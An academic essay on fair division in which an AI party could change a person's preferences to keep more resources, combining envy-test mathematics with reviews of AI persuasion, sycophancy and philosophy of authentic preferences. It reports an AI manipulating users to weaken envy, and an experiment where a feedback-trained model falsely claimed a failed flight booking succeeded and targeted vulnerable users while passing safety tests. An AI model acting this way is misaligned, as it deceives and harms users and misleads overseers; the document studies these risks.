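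These large changes must be larger still if people can trade what they receive. Even if Ines had no use for computing power, she might want the AI's 90 units to rent them out. Arnsperger (1995), in *Equality of Resources Revisited Using Induced Preferences*, made a related point about Dworkin's auction. He considered a case where people first bid for resources and then use them in an economy with production. In his view, Dworkin's idea makes sense only in terms of people's "induced preferences for resources", whereas the standard results on envy-freeness use their direct preferences. If Ines's preferences reflect what she could earn from computing power, the AI would have to make her lose interest in what the earnings could buy, or convince her that nobody would pay for it.

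The check for domination doesn't depend on anybody's preferences, so an AI can't defeat it by changing them. Fleurbaey and his co-authors prove that a more general version of the check, which says that whoever has more of everything is always at least as well off, conflicts with another plausible principle, that a person is better off with what she herself ranks higher.

Suppose Ines cares mostly about computing power and Tomas mostly about land, and each bundle lists computing power first and land second. Ines prefers (80, 10) to (11, 81), so she is better off with (80, 10). With (11, 81), she has more of both goods than Tomas has with (10, 80), so she is at least as well off as he is. Tomas prefers (10, 80) to (81, 11), so he is better off with (10, 80). With (81, 11), he has more of both goods than Ines has with (80, 10), so he is at least as well off as she is. Together, these comparisons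 imply that Ines is better off with (80, 10) than with (80, 10), which is impossible. The simple ban on domination avoids this contradiction because it compares only people's bundles within one division, not how well off they are. But the ban is easy to satisfy, because the AI only needs to give Ines a little more of one good than it keeps.

### When each has more of something

Suppose Ines gets (10, 60) and the AI keeps (90, 40). She has half as much land again as the AI, and the AI has nine times as much computing power. Now it matters how she weighs one good against the other. Let her value a bundle at

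$$v(C, L) = C^{a} L^{1-a},$$

where $a$ is the weight she puts on computing power. Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function. A person with these preferences spends a fraction $a$ of any budget on computing power and the rest on land, and as long as $a$ is strictly between 0 and 1, she prefers more of either good.

| Ines's weight on computing power | Value of her bundle (10, 60) | Value of the AI's bundle (90, 40) | Does she envy the AI? |
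|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.5 | 60.0 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 35.1 | 51.0 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 41.9 | 47.0 | Yes |
| 0.156 | 45.4 | 45.4 | No (tie) |
| 0.1 | 50.2 | 43.4 | No |

To find the point at which her envy ends, set her value for her own bundle at least as high as her value for the AI's:

$$10^{a}\,60^{1-a} \ge 90^{a}\,40^{1-a} \iff 1.5^{\,1-a} \ge 9^{\,a} \iff a \le \frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln 1.5 + \ln 9} \approx 0.156.$$

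With a weight of 0.156 on computing power, Ines wants more of it and would spend nearly a sixth of her budget on it, so she is neither satiated nor indifferent. To an outsider, she would seem like an ordinary person who likes land.

At her original weight of 0.5 and with 10 units of computing power, Ines would have needed 90 hectares to stop envying the AI. Lowering her weight to 0.156 therefore lets the AI keep 30 more hectares. The less land the AI leaves her, the further it has to lower her weight. If she has 80 hectares, a weight of 0.387 is low enough, but with 51 hectares the weight has to fall to about 0.018.

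### The equal-income market

So far the AI has chosen the division and then adjusted Ines's preferences to fit. Suppose instead it must use an equal-income market, in which it and Ines have the same budget and buy at market-clearing prices. The AI can still gain by changing her preferences beforehand, even though it can't pick the bundles.

Ines and the AI each get 100 tokens. The AI puts a weight of 0.9 on computing power, so it spends 90 tokens on computing power and 10 on land. Ines's original weight is 0.5, so she spends 50 on each. Together they spend 140 tokens on the 100 units of computing power and 60 on the 100 hectares of land, so the prices are 1.4 tokens a unit and 0.6 tokens a hectare. Ines gets 35.7 units of computing power and 83.3 hectares. The table shows what happens if the AI lowers her weight on computing power before the market opens.

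| Ines's weight | Price of computing power / land | Ines's bundle | AI's bundle | Value to the AI | Value to Ines by her original weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 / 0.6 | (35.7, 83.3) | (64.3, 16.7) | 56.2 | 54.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 / 0.8 | (25, 87.5) | (75, 12.5) | 62.7 | 46.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 / 1.0 | (10, 90) | (90, 10) | 72.2 | 30.0 |

Equal budgets guarantee that each of these divisions is envy-free. At a weight of 0.5, Ines values her own bundle at 54.6 and the AI's at 32.7. At a weight of 0.1, she values her own at 72.2 and the AI's at 12.5, so by her own values she is now further from envy.

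The division in the top row is the *uninfluenced division*, the one the same method would have produced if the AI had not changed anyone's preferences. Ines ranks her bundle in that division above the one she gets at a weight of 0.1, both by her earlier preferences (54.6 to 30) and by her current ones (76.6 to 72.2). Doubling both goods in a bundle doubles its value, so we can express gains and losses as amounts of goods. The AI gains as much as if it had received 29 per cent more of each good in its uninfluenced bundle. Ines loses the equivalent of 45 per cent of her uninfluenced bundle by her earlier preferences and about 6 per cent by her current ones.

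She is worse off even by her current preferences, although she now wants land and has more of it, because her own spending has driven up the price of land. She spends 90 tokens on land instead of 50, but she gets only 6.7 more hectares and gives up 25.7 units of computing power. At the new prices, her uninfluenced bundle would cost 119 tokens, which she can't afford. The AI could buy its own uninfluenced bundle for 81 tokens and have 19 left over.

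The AI gains here because it has made Ines's tastes less like its own. If it had raised her weight to 0.9 to match its own, they would have competed for computing power and ended up with (50, 50) each, and the value of the AI's bundle would have fallen from 56.2 to 50. Her two rankings would also have disagreed, because she would rank the uninfluenced division higher by her earlier preferences (54.6 to 50) but lower by her current ones (38.9 to 50).

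### No comparison with the division forgone

The envy test compares Ines's bundle with the AI's bundle in the same division. It doesn't compare either bundle with what she would have received in the uninfluenced division, so it can't detect that she has lost something.

Applying the test to her earlier preferences doesn't solve this. At her original weight of 0.5, she values both her final bundle of (10, 90) and the AI's bundle of (90, 10) at 30, so the division just barely passes. She doesn't envy the AI under either her earlier or her current preferences, even though she was better off in the uninfluenced division according to both. She would envy the AI under her earlier preferences only if it had pushed her weight below 0.1.

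Thomson calls requirements like envy-freeness "punctual" because they apply to each division problem separately. He contrasts them with "relational" requirements, which concern how a rule's choices should change when the problem changes. One relational requirement covers changes in preferences. If one person's preferences change, the others should all end up at least as well off as before, or all at most as well off. This requirement is based on solidarity, the idea that when circumstances change and nobody in particular is responsible, nobody should gain while others lose.

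Thomson proved that no rule that always picks an envy-free and efficient division can satisfy this requirement. Adding Tomas, whose weight on computing power is 0.1, and dividing the same 100 units and 100 hectares among the three of them shows how the equal-income market violates it. While Ines's weight is 0.5, Tomas gets (6.7, 60), which he values at 48.2. When the AI lowers Ines's weight to 0.1, she bids against him for land, and he gets (9.1, 47.4), which he values at 40.2. The value of the AI's bundle rises from 48.2 to 62.2. Tomas still envies nobody, although he is worse off by a ranking that has never changed.

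The requirement doesn't protect Ines, because it covers only people whose preferences stayed the same. To include her, we would have to decide which of her rankings to use. The rationale for the requirement also assumes that nobody is responsible for the change, but here the AI is.

Suppose instead that nobody influenced Ines. She spends a summer on a farm and decides she would rather grow vegetables than run simulations, so her weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The prices, the bundles and the AI's gain are the same as before, and by both her old and her new preferences, she would be better off with the division she would have had if she had never gone to the farm. Most people wouldn't think the AI owed her anything. In any market, people gain or lose when other people's tastes change. We can calculate that the AI benefited from the change in her preferences, but to find out whether the AI caused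 it, we need to know how it came about.

### Organisers who control a division

*Control of Fair Division*, by Aziz, Schlotter and Walsh, began computer science research into other ways of interfering with a division. Its "benevolent or malicious" organiser may act out of self-interest or to help some or all of the participants. The organiser knows how everyone ranks the items and can add, remove or replace items or participants. The organiser can also split them into groups, as a Cambridge college does when it allocates its better rooms first and considers first-year students before second-year students. None of the actions the paper lists changes what anybody wants.

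A small example shows how much that omission matters. Aziz and his co-authors consider items that people can't split, and they use a strict version of the envy test. A participant must be able to match each item in someone else's bundle with a different item of her own that she ranks higher. Suppose Ann and Ben both rank four items in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. No division passes, because whoever doesn't get item 1 has nothing to match it with. Removing item 1 creates the same problem with item 2, so an organiser who can only remove items has to remove them all. If the organiser can change Ben's order to 2, 1, 4, 3, then Ann can have items 1 and 3, Ben can have items 2 and 4, and the division passes with nothing removed.

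The power to change preferences also makes the organiser's calculations much easier. For two participants, Aziz and colleagues give fast algorithms for finding the smallest number of items to add or remove. For three, they prove that even deciding whether an envy-free division exists is *NP-complete*, so no known method solves every case quickly. An organiser who can change rankings doesn't need to search, because any division that gives everyone the same number of items passes if each person comes to rank her own items first. The numbers must be equal because the test assumes that more is better. As with domination, someone with fewer items than another participant will run out of items to match, whatever order she ranks them in.

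Later studies let the organiser intervene after a division. The organiser may be able to donate goods, as Zarah does, or move them between owners, which *Reaching Fairness by Reallocating Goods* (2026) studies. *How to Resolve Envy by Adding Goods* (Bentert, Bredereck and colleagues, 2025) leaves the existing division alone and adds goods from a pool. It shows that the organiser sometimes can't remove envy unless people's tastes differ. Suppose two people value everything identically, one has an item worth 1, the other has nothing, and every item in the pool is worth 2. However many items the organiser hands out, their totals will differ by an odd number, so one of them will always envy the other.

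Bentert and colleagues prove that an organiser with an unlimited supply of the goods in the pool can always remove the envy between two people who value those goods in different proportions. Suppose Ann envies Ben by 4 points. She values a laptop at 3 and a desk at 1, while he values each at 1. If the organiser gives Ann a laptop and Ben a desk, her envy falls by 2, and Ben's comparison of the two shares doesn't change because he values both items equally. Doing this twice removes Ann's envy. An organiser who could make two people's tastes diverge could therefore make some unsolvable cases solvable, as long as the pool held at least two kinds of item.

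A division in which nobody gets anything is trivially free of envy. *Envy-Free Allocations Respecting Social Networks* (2020) notes that wasting all the resources must therefore be ruled out. Boehmer and colleagues study preferences that change on their own after a division and create new envy. Their organiser responds by removing goods, and they limit how many it can remove, how far the participants' total utility may fall, or both.

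Unlike the envy test, the limit on how much total utility can be lost compares the final division with an earlier one, but it works only if people's utilities stay fixed. Suppose Ines has two items, each worth 10 points to her, and the organiser takes one away. If the organiser also gets her to value everything twice as highly, the remaining item is worth 20 points and her utility hasn't fallen. Doubling her values doesn't change her ranking, so it doesn't affect the envy test, but it does get round the limit.

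## Evidence that AI systems can change what people want

An AI would try to change what people want only if it had something to gain, and it would succeed only if people were susceptible to its influence. Evidence about the AI's incentives comes mostly from theory and simulated users, and evidence about people's susceptibility comes mostly from experiments in which researchers told an AI to persuade people.

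### The incentive to make people easier to satisfy

An assistant trained to maximise its user's future satisfaction can score well by giving her what she wants, but also by getting her to want things that are easier to provide. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) traces this argument partly to work published in 2019 by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also co-wrote the paper.

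In one thought experiment, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. During training, the assistant has learned that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well, so it ignores her original request and supports her unhealthy habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she might have found this outcome horrifying at the start.

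In another of their examples, an AI repeatedly chooses between showing Bob conspiracy theories and leaving him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each later one a score of 100. If leaving him alone scores nothing, an AI that shows him conspiracy theories at each of $H$ steps earns

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2),$$

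which is positive whenever there are more than two steps. The AI doesn't need a separate goal of changing Bob. It gains because each conspiracy theory counts at the value Bob places on it at the time.

An earlier version of this worry concerned recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos that people see. Some tastes are easier to serve than others, because more content exists for them or because people with strong tastes click more. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes shifted with what they saw. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove the users' tastes towards a single point, and one that optimised only for immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree. When the recommendations were random, tastes stayed more varied and drifted the other way. A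 recommender penalised for moving tastes away from this natural drift avoided the manipulation while still generating engagement.

The researchers made these users easy to influence, so the simulations show how a long-sighted recommender would treat such people but not how common they are. The researchers acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

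An AI could make Ines easier to satisfy without giving her less electricity. An assistant with no use for electricity has no reason to keep it from her, and giving her more may be the simplest way to please her. An AI that needs the electricity itself has a motive to reduce how much she wants, because it can keep whatever she stops wanting, even if she ends up no happier. This motive is inferred from how such divisions work, not from observations of AI systems. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that resources often go to whoever wins a contest of persuasion, and that an AI with the wrong objectives could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

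### Manipulation learned from user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models would act on such an incentive. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its own conversations. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. Nobody told the model to manipulate anyone, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

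In one setting, a user asks for a flight, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to claim that it had booked the flight, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The second tactic resembles engineered contentment because it could make the user stop wanting a trip that the model can't provide.

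In another setting, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist, and only some of them rated harmful encouragement highly. Even when these were just 2 per cent of users, the model learned to identify them from signs that they were gullible or dependent on it, and it behaved properly with everyone else. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, although it improved the test scores. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes left subtler manipulation behind.

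The use of simulated users again limits what we can conclude. In the advice setting, for example, simulated users who took up a harmful habit always enjoyed it and rated the model more highly afterwards, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Their experiments show that training on ratings can teach a model to manipulate people who reward manipulation. If real people seldom reward it, a model trained on their ratings would have much less opportunity to learn it.

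### Beliefs and opinions

People rank bundles partly by what they believe about the goods in them. If the AI convinces Ines that her house will soon need no electricity, she may rank a bundle of land higher than before, even though she still wants a warm house. Changing her beliefs can therefore be enough to remove her envy. Researchers have studied beliefs and opinions the most.

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on a political issue. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The average version of the AI raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.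 The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would raise it by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Details about the individual participant added only 0.4 points on average. An allocator might therefore gain less from knowing Ines well than from giving her a lot of information. But a short conversation about politics may not show what an AI could do with years of knowledge about her.

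A small open model could be made as persuasive as a much larger one. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the small model's replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o.

The 2026 study compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including canvassers from a British fundraising firm and 56 elite debaters. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations. The debaters, four of them world champions, helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The best performers in each of these groups won up to £1,000. All the conversations were in text, and nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

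| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points out of 100 | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching on the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the debaters seems to come from speed and volume. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12.

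Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. So Ines might not notice that the AI had changed her ranking with false claims. But correcting the claims could reverse this kind of change. If she returns to her old ranking after the correction, then only her beliefs had changed.

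### Single choices

People can agree with a statement without giving up any money, so the same researchers also ran an experiment with donations. Participants talked with an AI or with a canvasser from the fundraising firm, which had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

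In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues studied 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant entered a name and email address on a separate website. Talking with an AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

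These signatures are weaker evidence of changed preferences than they might seem. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Instructing the AI to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. The correlations behind this finding cover only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so a modest link between opinion change and signing could have gone undetected. Still, the AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition and increased signing mainly among those who had. Many of the extra signatures therefore probably came from people who already agreed with the petition and needed prompting to sign.

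An AI might similarly get Ines to sign away her electricity without changing how much she wants it. The division would still fail the envy test, even though she had agreed to it.

### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study, the researchers contacted some participants again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

The follow-up to the 2026 comparison with human persuaders found smaller effects. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same political positions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The donors received another £1 to give or keep about four and a half months after their conversations. Neither the AI nor the canvassers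 had a detectable effect on what they gave this time.

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) argues that behaviour often comes first and gives rise to new preferences, so someone who sets out to influence only behaviour may change preferences as well. Research reviewed in *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) suggests that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences were weak or uncertain beforehand. If that had happened here, people whom the AI had persuaded to give once should also have given more than others in the second donation. The follow-up showed no sign of this, though one small donation may be too little to start such a process.

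Kanwal and Tran also distinguish among passing wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and broad values such as security. The experiments measured gifts to particular causes and opinions about particular policies, so they give little reason to think that one conversation changes anything deeper.

Even so, a short-lived change may be enough for an allocator. Save the Children kept the money after the effect on the donors had worn off. If the parties divide land only once, Ines only has to be content on the day she agrees. If overseers repeat the envy test every year, the AI has to keep influencing her, and an assistant she talks to every day would have many chances to do so. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

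### Flattery and borrowed judgements

An AI that nobody has instructed to change users' minds may still influence them through *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to flatter users and agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with either a sycophantic AI or a more critical one. On a seven-point scale, those who talked with the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who talked with the critical one, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

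Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and said they were more likely to use it again, but they were asked right after the conversation, so this isn't evidence of lasting dependence. Every participant talked with an AI, so the results don't show how much of the difference arose because the critical AI made people more apologetic.

If anything, these results suggest that flattery works against engineered contentment, because a person who feels more in the right is less likely to settle for a small share. An AI that flattered Ines during a dispute with Tomas might lead her to demand more, which could suit Ines but wouldn't help an AI that wanted the land for itself. To benefit from flattery, that AI would have to praise her for needing little, which the experiment didn't test.

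In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool that protected users' privacy to examine 1.5 million everyday conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or in which a user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships and other personal matters.

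Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and seem to have sent its messages word for word. A few later regretted such messages, and one wrote "it wasn't me". Their regret suggests that Claude had changed what they did without changing what they valued. But in most cases the researchers could judge only the potential for harm, because they saw single conversations and not what users did or wanted afterwards.

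Handing a judgement to an AI doesn't necessarily change what a person wants. But if Ines asks the AI which bundle would suit her best and reports its answer as her own ranking, the AI has supplied the ranking used to test its own division for envy. She might do this willingly. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of these kinds. This finding and the high ratings for sycophantic answers give some real-world support to the assumption behind the experiments with simulated users, that people sometimes reward an AI for influence that does them no good.

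### Accepting a smaller share

None of these studies measured whether an AI can get people to accept a smaller share so that the AI can have a larger one. The participants weren't dividing anything with the AI, and nobody asked them to compare their bundle with another party's.

The donations come closest to engineered contentment, because people gave up money after talking with an AI. But the money went to a charity, and someone who gives it 21 pence presumably thinks that children need the money more than she does, not that 79 pence is as good for her as a pound. The simulated traveller whom the model tried to talk out of a flight is closer in one way, since the model benefited when the traveller wanted less, but that traveller was another language model.

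People might resist more strongly when their own livelihood is at stake. The experiments concerned a £1 bonus and policies on which many participants may have had no firm view. Even then, 52 per cent of participants who initially opposed a position still did not support it after talking with the AI. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue, and most people know more about their own needs than about public policy. The researchers paid everyone to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would otherwise sit through such long, dense political conversations. That doubt applies less to an assistant that people already consult about their daily lives.

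On the other hand, the AI may not need a large effect. When it left Ines 10 units of computing power and kept 90, she needed 90 of the 100 hectares to stop envying it. If it lowered her weight on computing power from 0.5 to 0.45, she would need only about 86, and the AI could keep four more. There is no way to convert a nine-point shift in someone's political opinions into a change in this weight, so we can't use the existing results to estimate how many hectares the AI could gain from a conversation.

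An experiment could directly measure whether an AI changes what people want. Researchers could give each participant and an AI real goods to divide, and let the AI keep whatever the participant gave up. Some participants would first talk with this AI, and others with one that had nothing to gain. The researchers would then offer everyone a swap with the AI, to distinguish participants who had stopped wanting the AI's bundle from those who were merely in a better mood. They could correct any false claims and repeat the offer to find out whose beliefs had changed. A final offer some months later would show whether any new preferences had lasted.

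## Judging a preference by how it was formed

Even if such an experiment found that an AI had really changed what Ines wants, we would still have to decide whether the envy test should use her new ranking. Tom Parr defends the test's reliance on people's own rankings, but he limits it to *authentic* judgements and says that unjust indoctrination should not affect the verdict. If somebody has indoctrinated Ines into thinking her small share is as good as any other, her lack of envy doesn't make the division fair.

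Parr does not define "authentic". Indoctrination is easy to judge, but other cases are harder. An AI might use good arguments to talk Ines out of wanting something, or change her so thoroughly that she is glad of the change. His restriction closes the loophole only if it excludes the right cases.

Ronald Dworkin had put a similar restriction on his auction in "The Place of Liberty", the third part of his series on equality. Under his *principle of authenticity*, the auction is fair only if the bidders have been free to form and examine the convictions and tastes they bring to it. He uses the principle to argue that equality of resources requires special protection for freedoms such as speech, conscience and association. The principle also covers the bidders' freedom to influence one another's opinions, because what each can buy depends on what the others want.

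These freedoms are conditions for forming preferences, and a particular preference can still be doubtful when all of them are met. Ines might be free to read anything and talk to anybody, yet take most of her ideas about computing power from one AI. The freedom to influence other bidders could also count in the AI's favour, since the AI is itself a party to the division.

*Reformulating Equality of Resources* (Arnsperger 1997) argues that economists have misinterpreted Dworkin's theory, largely because Dworkin was imprecise, and that both the envy test and the preferences it uses need reformulating. In 1995, Arnsperger had distinguished people's direct preferences from their preferences for resources they can put to use in an economy. That distinction clarifies why Ines wants computing power, but an AI could instill either kind of preference. The AI might convince her that running simulations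 is dull, or that nobody would pay to rent her machines.

One case for comparing definitions of authenticity is the division in which Ines has 10 units of computing power and 60 hectares of land, and the AI has 90 units and 40 hectares. With her original weight of 0.5 on computing power, she envies the AI. Over several months, the AI gets her to want less computing power. Her weight falls to 0.1 and her envy disappears. The AI may have given her accurate information, lied to her, used a technique she didn't notice, or cut off her computing power until she stopped missing it.

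### Endorsement on reflection

Many philosophers have thought that a preference is a person's own if she endorses it. Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. If a smoker craves a cigarette but wishes she didn't, the craving isn't fully hers. Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin) similarly defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires, and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences.

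This definition would protect Ines from a clumsy AI. Suppose she used to run climate simulations and the AI has worn down her interest in them, but she wishes she still cared. She doesn't endorse her new ranking, so the envy test shouldn't use it. But if the AI had also taught her to admire a simple life on the land, she would be glad to have lost interest, and the same ranking would count as authentic.

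Marilyn Friedman objected to Gerald Dworkin that other people can instil higher-order desires too. The obedient wife in her example was brought up to want to be rid of her reluctance to wash the dishes. If higher-order desires have authority, her reluctance isn't really her own. Friedman thinks she would be more autonomous if she acted on the reluctance and tried to give up the ideal of obedience. Colburn adds that the woman may have adopted this ideal because her society offers so little to independent-minded women, in which case the ideal is itself an adaptive preference. He also asks why higher-order desires should have special authority.

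The wife in Friedman's example feels some resistance, but Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, describes a woman who feels none. She lives in a society where women commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She chooses to do the same, identifies with the choice completely, and has no desire at any level that conflicts with it. She is fully autonomous on the endorsement view, but Enoch thinks her lack of inner conflict makes her less so.

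A defender of Frankfurt could accept this result and argue that if nothing in the woman objects to the preference, it is not alien to her. On this view, her going hungry may be bad or unjust, but it is no less autonomous than anything else people do. Enoch finds this reply too depressing to accept without looking for an alternative. Accepting it would also make Parr's restriction useless against a skilled AI, because the more completely the AI changed Ines, the more authentic her new ranking would be.

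Gerald Dworkin gave a better reply, which was to require that the person's reflection also be independent, meaning free of influences such as hypnotic suggestion, coercive persuasion and subliminal messages. That would rule out an ideal of the simple life that the AI had instilled by hypnosis. But he admitted he could give no general account of what separates these influences from those that improve reflection, such as a good education.

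### Influence that has to stay hidden

Colburn offers a partial account. He defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision, and he says that a person decides for herself if she meets two conditions. First, she must endorse her values, or be disposed to endorse them if she reflected. A talented pianist who becomes a cancer researcher may never have weighed one career against the other, but she could explain her choice if asked. Second, her reflection must be independent, which it isn't if her values are the product of *covert influence*.

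An influence is covert in this sense if it explains a person's preference only while she doesn't know that it does. In an example Colburn borrows from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and in the interval people in the audience want ice cream. They think they want it because it is delicious. If they then learn about the advertisements, some may still want ice cream for reasons of their own, and others will disown the desire as an unwanted craving. Either way, the advertisements alone no longer explain a sincere preference.

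Crisp thinks ordinary advertising often works in the same way. An advertisement might link a brand of cosmetics to an unconscious desire for adventure, but few people would buy the cosmetics if the advertisement openly gave that desire as the reason. An AI could similarly choose what Ines reads so that computing power keeps appearing in stories about lonely people. She would find it ridiculous if the AI told her to give up her simulations because the people in those stories were lonely.

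Lies are also covert, because they work only while they are hidden. If the AI falsely tells Ines that her simulations would run just as well on 10 units, she will give that as the reason for her new ranking, but it can no longer be her reason once she learns that the AI made it up.

Cutting off Ines's computing power also influences her covertly, even if the AI does it openly. Colburn points out that the fox can't go on believing the grapes are sour once he realises he believes it only because he can't reach them. Similarly, Ines may know who cut off her power, but if she now finds simulations boring only because she can't run them, she can't realise this and still sincerely find them boring.

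By contrast, character planning is open, because the person knows that she is changing her wants and why. Colburn allows that someone who asks an expert to change her preferences by hidden techniques may still be planning her character, since she made the important decision openly. Ines could ask the AI to do this for her, but her request would not be independent if the AI had covertly put the idea in her head.

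### Open and accurate persuasion

Suppose instead that the AI tells Ines it wants the computing power for itself and then gives her accurate information. It shows her that most of her simulations repeat published work, and that the land would support a project she has wanted to start for years. She checks all this and changes her mind. She and an outside observer would both say that the evidence convinced her. Nothing about the change is covert, so Colburn's condition gives no reason to exclude her new ranking, however persuasive the AI is and however much it gains.

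That may be the right answer. People often learn useful things from someone who stands to gain by teaching them, as when a bicycle shop convinces a commuter that she doesn't need a second car. If Ines's simulations did repeat other people's work, her old ranking rested on a mistake, and it would be odd to call it more authentic than her new one.

But the AI can be accurate without being open. Suppose there are a hundred relevant facts, fifty in favour of keeping the computing power and fifty against, and the AI mentions only the fifty against. Ines thinks the balance of the evidence convinced her, when in fact the AI's selection did. If she would give the facts less weight on learning how the AI chose them, the influence was covert, even though every statement was true. If the AI hides its interest in the outcome, the effect may be similar. That matters little when she can check the argument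 herself, but a great deal if she took the AI's word for something because she thought it had nothing to gain.

Suppose the AI admits that it picked the fifty facts because they suit it, and Ines is still convinced. She may try to allow for the bias and fail, because the fifty facts she knows are vivid and she can't think of the others. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over expert debaters seemed to come from how much it could write and how fast. Knowing this wouldn't necessarily help a person keep up. The AI's influence on Ines isn't covert, since it was fully disclosed, but she may have had little chance to resist it. Colburn claims that covert influence is enough to destroy independence, but he leaves open whether a person who is free of it is independent. His account therefore leaves this case undecided, and a separate condition would have to settle it, perhaps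 one requiring that Ines have an equally capable adviser on the other side.

An accurate argument can also give someone a reason to stop wanting a thing without showing that the thing is worth less. The AI might tell Ines that she will never get more than 10 units, and that she would be happier if she stopped wanting more. Both statements may be true, though the first is true only because the AI has decided to keep the rest. Enoch compares reasons like these to an offer of money for believing that the number of stars is even. The money is a reason to want the belief, but it isn't evidence about the stars. Similarly, being happier without the desire is no reason to think that computing power is worth less. Enoch thinks that adaptive preferences are often irrational in this way, but that the irrationality alone doesn't make them any less the person's own. His example is a teenager who would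 most like to be a composer, finds that she lacks the talent, and talks herself into preferring philosophy even to a great career in music. She may be deceiving herself a little, but nobody has wronged her.

### Unjust causes

Enoch proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if an injustice against the person shaped it in the appropriate way. In Aesop's fable, the fox can't reach the grapes, but nobody has wronged him. His new preference may be irrational, but injustice hasn't made it less autonomous. Suppose instead that the fox was entitled to the grapes and could reach them, but someone took them away. If he then stopped wanting grapes, he would have lost some of his autonomy.

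He arrives at this proposal by rejecting two others. Unlike Nussbaum, who judges preferences by their content, he doesn't think content can show whether a preference is a person's own. If others used unjust means to make someone want something good instead of something bad, her new preference would have good content but wouldn't be her own. A woman might also autonomously go hungry for her husband's sake, out of pure love, in a society where nobody expected it of her. So he looks at how preferences form. But outside causes shape everyone's preferences, and he doubts that a morally neutral list of bad causes would be enough to identify the harmful ones. Coercion and manipulation are hard to define without moral judgements, and a bare list wouldn't explain why the causes on it undermine autonomy.

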